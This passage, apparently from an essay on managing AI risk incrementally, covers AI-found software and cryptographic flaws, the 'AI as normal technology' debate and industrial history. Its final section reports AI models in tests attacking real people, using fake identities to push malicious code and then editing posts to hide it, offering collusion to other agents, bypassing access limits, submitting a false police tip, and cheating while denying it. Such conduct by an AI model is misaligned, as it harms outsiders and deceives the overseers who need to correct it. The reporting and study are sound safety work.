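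Ten billion dollars was around 0.01% of that year's world output, and about a ninth of the damage from Hurricane Maria. So even an attacker bent on destruction did limited damage. Insurance was less reliable. Insurers can pay for many separate losses, but they are reluctant to cover one that hits all their customers at once. Merck's insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war, and a New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck only in 2023. By then Lloyd's of London had told its insurers to exclude the worst state-backed cyber-attacks from their cyber policies.

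### Finding flaws and fixing them

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave large technology companies and maintainers of free software early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was unwilling to release to everyone. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*, OpenAI also held back a model so that software makers could use it to fix their products first.

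An AI model can now find a security flaw overnight, but fixing one takes far longer. Anthropic described engineers with no security training who asked Mythos Preview to look for a serious flaw in the evening and had a working attack by morning. When Anthropic announced the project, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found, partly because most of the reports were new.

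Once a patch comes out, attackers can study it to work out what it repairs, so organisations need to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. The security company Mandiant found that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a flaw in 2018–19, but only five days in 2023. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations completely fixed only about 54% of flaws in the devices that connect their networks to the internet during the year, and took a median of 32 days to do it. A company that takes 32 days would have finished a month before the average attacker in 2018–19, but nearly four weeks after the average attacker in 2023. This comparison is rough because the two studies cover different sets of flaws, and both predate Mythos Preview.

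Organisations have good reasons to be slow to install updates. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In a post collected under *Entries Tagged "computer security"*, Schneier doubts that AI will patch flaws as easily as it finds them, because patching requires a broader understanding of the system and more testing. But he thinks AI could shorten the delay in patching if it also learned to write and test patches reliably.

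### Whether defenders or attackers gain

Optimists forecast that defenders will win because they go first. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes an industry letter from August on a "defenders' window", a period in which AI can repair weaknesses that have built up for years. A program contains a limited number of flaws, so if AI finds and fixes them faster than programmers add new ones, attackers will eventually run short of flaws to exploit. Software makers can also check new code before anyone installs it.

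The pessimistic forecast concerns the vulnerabilities that organisations will not patch in time. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a backlog of technical problems that every organisation has built up by putting short-term gains ahead of resilience. Skilled people with AI can now exploit that backlog at scale. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC says it expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. A joint statement by intelligence agencies, quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*, gives a timeline of months.

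Both forecasts can come true for different people. A phone that updates itself overnight will probably become safer, but a hospital scanner whose maker went bankrupt ten years ago will not, and AI makes it easier to attack. AI undermines Odlyzko's point about unused weaknesses most, because that point relied on attackers not having the time to try everything.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, within minutes. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, the North Korean group it also holds responsible for stealing $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025. Condon (2026) reports in *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* that Binance had reserves to cover 90% of the missing assets and promised to repay its customers in full.

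People disagree about how much AI contributed to the Binance theft. Security experts believe that North Korean hackers use AI to research their targets and trick employees (Constantin, 2026, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*). The thieves moved the money through thousands of seemingly automated transactions (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). But Binance's own investigation, which Futurism reported in November, described months of preparation, sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was the only new element, and that it belonged to Binance.

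Segal's reading fits the public evidence better. An ordinary script can automate transactions, and the job interviews are an old trick. The frictions that Odlyzko described still applied. The thieves needed months to get in, and an expert Condon quotes expects the laundering to take months too, while investigators trace the funds. But these frictions did not stop a theft four times the size of the Bybit one. Companies that give AI tools access to their systems also create a new target, because attackers can hijack those tools.

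### Weaknesses in cryptography

A flaw in the mathematics of an encryption method is harder to fix than a flaw in a program, because everyone who uses the method has to replace it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reported that Mythos Preview had found better attacks on HAWK, a new method for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use.

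By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the US government, and they withheld their methods. They said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US standards for *post-quantum cryptography*, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards, to the first half of 2027.

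Three days earlier, US agencies had said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) nevertheless told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move. Existing federal deadlines run from 2030 to 2035. In Britain, Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to use it, and that the agency kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection.

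The public still doesn't know which methods are affected, or whether the findings break them or only weaken them (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, was briefed and advised people to assume the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two families behind most secure websites. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects this and other reactions. The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they advised businesses to move quickly.

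Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, objects to the secrecy and wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk. He also cites a Reuters report that the NSA has already halted AI research on cryptography at the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI argue against slowing such research, because adversaries would make the same discoveries anyway. Secrecy allows more time for repairs, but it also weakens the feedback that Lindblom's method depends on, because most of the people who have to make the repairs can't see what they are repairing.

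So far this looks like successful muddling. The finders warned the defenders first, and a replacement already existed, partly by luck, because cryptographers had spent years preparing it for a different threat. However, in separate papers in November, Anthropic reported results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the replacement standards. It said the results had no practical consequences today but lowered its long-term confidence in lattices of that type.

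Some of the harm may also be beyond repair. The NSA says adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, and better encryption adopted in 2027 won't protect a message copied in 2024.

### Bounded harm and fast recovery

Muddling through has worked for computer security because each failure did limited damage and recovery was usually complete before the next serious failure. Both conditions are necessary, and the second can fail suddenly.

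Suppose a company needs ten days on average to recover from a major attack, about as long as Maersk took, and has one team to do the work. If an attack comes during a recovery, it has to wait its turn. When attacks come at random and recovery times also vary at random, the average time from an attack to full recovery is

R ÷ (1 − R/T),

where R is the average recovery time and T is the average time between attacks.

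| Average time between attacks | Average time until recovery |
|---|---|
| 1,000 days | 10 days |
| 100 days | 11 days |
| 20 days | 20 days |
| 12 days | 60 days |
| 11 days | 110 days |
| 10 days or less | The backlog grows without limit |

A tenfold increase in attacks, from one every 1,000 days to one every 100, will barely affect the company. But an increase from one every 20 days to one every 11 makes recovery take more than five times as long. A good record at the old rate is therefore poor evidence that the company could handle a higher one. AI could move the company down the table by making attacks more frequent, or back up by speeding recovery.

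Faster recovery does not help when harm is too large or too permanent to recover from. Computer failures have stayed limited partly because backups exist, and partly because organisations use different systems and rarely all fail together. Attackers' motives have also limited the damage. Most attackers were thieves who needed their victims to stay in business, and even the states that attacked for other reasons depended on the same world economy as their targets. An AI system pursuing its own aims might not need its victims or the world economy.

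## Electricity, factories and the view of AI as a normal technology

Computer security stayed manageable partly because attackers had limited time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think slow adoption will keep AI manageable. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes the fullest case for a long, untidy transition that people can handle.

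"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything. It expects AI to transform the economy over decades, and it regards AI as a tool that people can and should control without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. The paper calls this the median outcome but gives no probabilities. It describes a way of muddling through but declines to predict what comes afterwards, arguing that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have planned for an industrial world, but that trying to predict computers would have been futile.

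### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a new AI model does little to the economy until somebody builds a product from it, people learn to use the product, and organisations change to suit it. Each stage has its own speed limits. Narayanan's World Bank slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages with AI for programmers:

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
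|---|---|---|
| Methods | A language model | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | The model can do a task, but not reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with it | People learn slowly, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Adaptation is the slowest stage. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan says that adaptation takes decades and has not really started, even in software.

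The early stages also depend on the later ones, because developers learn from use. Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life*, published by Second Thoughts, highlights the essay's comparison between chess and driving. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because they had to learn on real roads and developers could not safely put many of them there at once. Narayanan and Kapoor think most important work is more like driving than chess.

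Unreliability also holds products back. Narayanan describes an AI agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks. If it always succeeds on the same 70%, a company can give it those tasks and leave the rest to people. But if every task has a 30% chance of failing, the chance of getting ten in a row right is 0.7^10, or about 3%, and somebody has to check everything. The agent would get the same score in both cases on the tests that his team examined. Across models released over roughly two years, the team found that accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

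Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say they expect gradual effects even if AI's abilities keep improving rapidly. This corrects a common misreading that the essay predicts an end to that improvement. Their view is consistent, but nobody can test it just by watching whether new models are disappointments or breakthroughs, so the evidence has to come from workplaces.

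### Electric power from 1882 to the 1920s

The main historical example in *AI as Normal Technology* is the electrification of factories, which the economist Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). David wanted to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. In 1987, Robert Solow had joked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David pointed out that somebody could have said the same about electricity in 1900.

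Thomas Edison opened power stations in London and New York in 1882. Seventeen years later, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share did not reach half until about 1920.

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft down to the machines. Managers had to place machines where the belts could reach them, and the whole shaft turned even if only one machine was working. The first owners to buy electric motors kept this layout. They replaced the engine with one big motor, or used several smaller ones to drive groups of machines, and saved some fuel.

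The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then line the machines up in the order of the work, put up cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

David attributes the delay to several causes. Many old mills still worked too well to be worth scrapping, electricity was expensive until large utilities brought the price down, and architects and engineers needed years to learn how to design the new plants. Productivity in American manufacturing barely grew in the 1910s but rose about 5% a year in the 1920s. The spread of electric motors statistically accounts for about half of that acceleration.

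Tractors spread slowly too. Only 4% of American farms had one by 1920, according to Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma*, though mechanised farming eventually raised American GDP by 8%.

I would not apply the forty-year figure to AI. A company can start using AI without tearing down a building or waiting for a power line, so it avoids some of the most expensive causes of the delay. It still has to retrain people and rearrange their work. David himself warned that computers differ from dynamos because information is a different kind of commodity from electric current. Electrification is good evidence that reorganising work takes longer than inventing a machine, but much weaker evidence of how many years the reorganising will take with AI.

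### Wages and the Factory Acts

Productivity figures also leave out what happened to the workers. The best-studied case is Britain's steam-powered industrialisation. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%, or about 0.2% a year. Much of the gain went to the owners of capital. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages rose by 123% and output per worker by 90%. Historians dispute how long wages lagged, and Gregory Clark's wage figures start to rise earlier than Allen's. But if Allen is roughly right, a worker could have lived a whole life during the Industrial Revolution without gaining much from it.

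Parliament responded with a long series of Factory Acts:

| Year | What the Act did | What it left undone |
|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Limited apprentices in textile mills to 12 hours a day | Ignored other children, and relied on unpaid visitors to enforce it |
| 1819 | Banned children under nine from cotton mills | Provided no inspectors |
| 1833 | Limited children under 13 to eight hours, and appointed four paid inspectors | Inspectors couldn't check ages, because Britain did not yet register births |
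| 1844 | Limited women to 12 hours, and required guards on machines | Left men's hours alone |
| 1847 | Limited women and teenagers to ten hours | Employers used relays of workers, which made the hours hard to check |
| 1850 | Fixed when the working day could start and end | Lengthened the day to ten and a half hours |
| 1867 | Extended the rules to most other industries | Left small workshops to local authorities, which did little |

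This is very close to Lindblom's method of small, repeated corrections. Parliament usually acted on a fault that an earlier Act had exposed, and after 1833 it had inspectors to report such faults. But it took 65 years to get from the first Act to one that reached most industries.

The muddle of industrialisation did end, and it left the world permanently changed. Great Britain's population grew from about 10.5 million in 1801 to 37 million in 1901, when most people lived in towns. The pre-industrial economy could not have fed that many people. Power looms had almost wiped out handloom weaving, which had employed perhaps 240,000 people in the 1820s. Nobody could have gone back to the old economy, but industrialisation was not a decisive outcome as defined earlier, because the long-run future stayed open.

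Wages and working hours improved partly because factory owners still needed workers, who could strike and, later, vote. If AI could do most jobs, workers would lose much of that bargaining power. The comparison with factories is therefore better evidence that a society can survive such a change than that workers will share the gains.

Makrehchi (2025) argues in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that no past transition broke completely with what came before, and that disruptive changes eventually became governable through new norms and institutions. The examples include the Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europe's people, so a society can absorb a shock by this standard and still suffer terribly.

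### Control and resilience

The essay also argues that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Narayanan and Kapoor say that readers can accept their view of the economy without accepting this argument about safety.

Discussions of control often focus on two extremes, trusting the AI's own values or having a human approve every action. The essay, as summarised in Newman's analysis, lists many options in between. Developers can test a system before release, monitor it in use, restrict it to the abilities its job requires, and add circuit breakers that stop it when it exceeds set limits. They can also use simpler, more trusted AI to supervise other AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI what to do and checking the results. In the keynote, Narayanan compares this to operating a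 crane, which does the heavy lifting while a person stays in control.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that market forces will encourage companies to keep AI under control, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. That seems right for a bank or a hospital, but it is less clear for a company that can leave others to bear the consequences of its mistakes, or that would lose more from delay than from errors.

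Newman concludes that the whole view "mostly boils down to one prediction and one choice". The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of earlier technologies. The choice is to keep humans in charge, even when capable AI makes it tempting not to. Relying on people to choose well is also the weak point in von Neumann's argument, which depended on a long run of correct decisions. Narayanan does not assume that they will. He says that a future in which AI owns and runs companies would be dystopian whether or not the AI was aligned, and that preventing it will take hard political work.

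Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, rather than drastic measures that make sense only if one forecast is correct. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) compares resilience with nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. They think restrictions would delay its spread by a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. If a cheaper training method then made the restrictions ineffective, a country that had relied on them would have no other defence. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, a resilience measure, helps against a biological attack whether or not the attacker used AI.

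They wrote this in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who discusses whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). By their account, Thompson agrees with them about jobs but is much more worried about cyber-attacks and biological weapons.

In their reply, they concede that attackers can do damage with AI straight away, without waiting for any organisation to change how it works. The speed limits that delay AI's benefits therefore do little to delay its misuse, and safety depends on how well defenders prepare. They also admit that resilience requires many agencies to work together, which the US government does badly, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are under-defended.

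I find the case for resilience convincing for harms that people can recover from, and most of the paper's examples are such harms. The case is much weaker for an irrecoverable catastrophe, since resilience partly means recovering afterwards. A delay of a few months can also be useful. In 2026, software makers used early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to repair flaws before attackers could find them.

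### What the 2026 figures show

AI's abilities have grown faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about AI's abilities now look doubtful. They wrote in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't quite acting against one's interests,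 but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that humans are already near the limit of persuasiveness.

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

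The share of businesses using AI has grown faster than electric motors' share of factory power did. The Census Bureau's figure for AI use has risen about sixfold in three years, from just under 4% in late 2023, though the Bureau has since widened its question. Electric motors took two decades to go from under 5% of factory power to half. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a business counts as using AI if it uses any at all, while the figure for motors measures how much of the work they did.

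For AI, a closer equivalent would be the share of working hours spent using it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. Their guide distinguishes deployment, which makes a technology available, from diffusion, which is people taking it up. OpenAI can offer a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after it released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on a given day.

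Spending on AI fits the view of AI as a normal technology less well. Skilled forecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Customers evidently find AI worth paying for, even if most companies can't yet see the benefit in their profits. That revenue is still less than 0.1% of world output.

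Overall, the figures so far support the economic half of the view. They are weaker evidence against a sudden change, because people who expect one don't think the average business matters much.

### If AI does the adopting

The main objection to the comparison with electricity is that AI might be able to reorganise workplaces and train workers to use it, which electric motors could not do. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Scott Alexander and colleagues, argues that AI is easy to fit into existing work because it resembles a person. A lawyer can consult it like a paralegal, without waiting for the firm to reorganise. The paper also argues that the boldest users will set the pace of adoption. In its scenario, the most important adopters are governments, armed forces and AI companies, and the companies could use AI to speed up AI research. Sufficiently capable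 AI could then help remove the remaining barriers, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape.

The two sides disagree even about how AI is used today. Alexander and colleagues cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospitals arranging it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys evidently measured different things, and neither shows how often AI changed what a doctor did.

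Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the slowest steps happen outside the AI. Testing a new medical treatment can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients, however quickly a computer designs it. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the harm from the delay is well known. They also think some gains cancel out. If AI makes lawsuits easier to file, for instance, both sides need more legal work.

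Some arithmetic shows what this disagreement depends on. Suppose AI does a share p of the work in some process s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s).

| Share of the work AI speeds up | If it does that share 10 times faster | If it does that share instantly |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 1.4 times faster overall | 1.5 times |
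| Two-thirds | 2.5 times | 3 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result, so even instant coding would make the whole job only 1.5 times faster. But if AI could do 90% of the steps in a forty-year transition ten times faster, the transition would take less than eight years. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on the share of work that AI can speed up staying fairly low, and their critics expect it to keep rising.

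The reply about outside bottlenecks works well for medicines and air traffic control, where the law requires people to wait, but less well where a newcomer can avoid the old organisation. David found that the industries quickest to adopt electric motors included those that were growing fast and building new plants, because they had no old layout to preserve. A company built around AI from the start has the same advantage, and starting one costs far less than building a factory.

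Narayanan and Kapoor don't believe that self-improving AI would remove the outside limits. But in a footnote to their guide, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if somebody builds such AI. Alexander and colleagues expect somebody to build it within two to ten years.

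## AI incidents and what was changed after them

Slow adoption would help mainly by giving people time to learn from AI's failures. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience depends on this kind of learning, as does Lindblom's case for small steps. Hundreds of millions of people have started using AI chatbots since late 2022, so there is now a record of failures and of what companies did about them.

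### Two early cases

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. Within days they were posting long conversations in which it insulted or threatened them, and it urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. On 17 February Microsoft capped conversations at five questions each, because the trouble came mostly in long ones. The cap largely stopped the threats, and Microsoft began to loosen it within a week. The harm was slight and the fix was quick, but in November 2022 a user in India had already complained on a Microsoft support forum about similar behaviour.

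In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people so heavily that it congratulated one user for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days. It later explained that some expert testers had found the model slightly off before release, but the standard tests and user ratings had looked good, and it had no test for flattery, so it added one. A milder form of the problem remained. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did.

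### The British test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cyber-security exercise 122 times in July 2026, using seven models. Each model had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To measure the most the models could do, AISI left them connected to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

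In ten of the runs, a model acted against real people or organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. One agent also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used its accounts.

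The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The activity had begun on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour, but it relied on general monitoring not designed for the exercise.

AISI responded by adding live monitoring and tighter network controls, and its staff must now justify internet access each time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests. AISI also checks that tasks can be solved, because in some runs a mistake in the instructions had made the exercise look impossible. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI had searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed.

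The faulty instructions don't fully explain the attack, since some runs went wrong even when the model had everything it needed. Another possible explanation was that Mythos 5 had mistaken the maintainer for part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the incident on a simulated internet. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work to make clear that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 such clarifications, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the notes included an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

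When the researchers asked the model directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Its arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding tool, though many human programmers have one. The paper calls this "motivated reasoning", and Anthropic called the conduct in the incident "a severe form of dishonesty". Motivated reasoning weakens the automated monitors that companies commonly use to read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the monitor would probably have missed the problem because the reasoning made the action look justified.

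### Whether the problem came back

To find out whether other models behave in the same way, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated exercises and counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% |
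| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% |

Anthropic's later models seem to have almost stopped attacking, while OpenAI's models attacked more often as they became more capable. Both trends are less clear than they look. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its surroundings as fabricated in 89% of runs, so it might behave differently on the real internet, though the attacks still broke its instructions. GPT-5.5 made no attacks, but this is not very reassuring because the reasons it gave for not attacking were mostly practical obstacles, which a more capable model could overcome.

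Anthropic's newer models also suspected that their alignment was being tested far more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't say whether the newer models behave better or just recognise tests more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this.

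Anthropic's own figures suggest a smaller improvement. In its simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Misconduct therefore fell by a factor of 200 in AISI's test but by a factor of less than three in Anthropic's. The tests measured different things, but a gap this large is a good reason not to rely on either alone.

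### Anthropic's other incidents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during cyber-security tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside company's test environment had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

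The search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the wider search found no other cases as serious. Anthropic notified the affected organisations and, according to eWeek, also paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring.

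In October the company reported less serious actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, and bypassed limits on data access and on its own browsing tool. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the known cases had "minimal real-world impact". Most were what the company calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction when it should stop.

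On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On a police site, it submitted a form suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip stayed in the site's records, labelled as spam, and never reached the police. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police put the delay at two months and called it unacceptable.

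Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). The White House responded to the disclosure by directing AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

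Claude sent the Philadelphia tip before either Anthropic or AISI had disclosed anything, so the tip, though disclosed in October, does not show that the summer's repairs had failed. Going after real targets was a common failure. Järviniemi and colleagues cite incidents from 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Google and Meta also did so.

### How often models misbehave

Anecdotes can't show whether a failure is rare. In AISI's simulated exercises, the rate of attempted attacks varied widely between models, even those from the same company. It ranged from 0% to 60% among Anthropic's models and from 0% to 32% among OpenAI's, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about the same company's other models.

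*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI also gave cyber-security tasks to five leading models and caught all five cheating. Most did not admit it when questioned, which matters because asking the model is the easiest way to find out what happened.

Rates in ordinary use are far lower, since tests are designed to provoke bad behaviour. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety documentation for Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. Over a billion completions, that could still mean up to 100,000 evasions and 2,000 clear cases of dishonesty, counting only what the monitors caught.

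Public counts of incidents are harder to interpret. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile largely from news reports, recorded 149 incidents for 2023 and 233 for 2024, a rise of 56%, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Over roughly the same period, ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 100 million to 300 million, so incidents per user may well have fallen. The count also depends on what journalists find interesting and what companies choose to disclose. Anthropic's January incident could not have appeared in any public database until the company found it in August. If more companies search their own records, the count will rise even if their models are improving.

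### Four conditions for learning from failure

An incident makes the next one less likely only if somebody notices the failure, traces it to the right cause, survives it, and corrects it before a stronger model arrives.

AISI took three days to notice its incident, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the one from January. Sometimes only an outsider notices. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors used Claude models without permission through an access route that stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic learned of the problem from a tip, contained it within 90 minutes, and closed the route the same day.

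**Attribution.** The Philadelphia tip was in the police site's records, but nobody there knew that an AI had written it, so it looked like spam and did not serve as a warning. Even when investigators know which model was responsible, they have to work out how much of the incident was due to the model and how much to its circumstances. If AISI had blamed only the faulty instructions, it would have corrected them and learned nothing about Mythos 5.

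**Survival.** People can learn from warnings only if enough of them arrive before an irrecoverable failure. Suppose a fraction q of serious failures is irrecoverable, and society needs k survivable ones before it takes proper action. If the failures are independent, the chance of getting all k warnings first is

(1 − q)^k.

If 1% of serious failures are irrecoverable and society needs ten warnings, it has about a 90% chance of getting all ten before an irrecoverable failure. If 10% are irrecoverable, the chance falls to 35%, or to 73% if society needs only three warnings. The 2026 incidents described here were all survivable, but we can't infer from them what share of failures will be irrecoverable with more capable systems.

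**Correction in time.** Suppose a failure takes D days to notice on average, with the exact time varying at random, and then F days to fix. If a stronger model arrives after M days, the chance of fixing the failure first is

1 − e^(−(M − F)/D),

as long as M is greater than F. With 30 days for the fix, the result is:

| Average time to notice | Next model in 120 days | Next model in 60 days |
|---|---|---|
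| 3 days, as in AISI's incident | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 81 days, as with the police tip | 67% | 31% |
| 210 days, as with the January incident | 35% | 13% |

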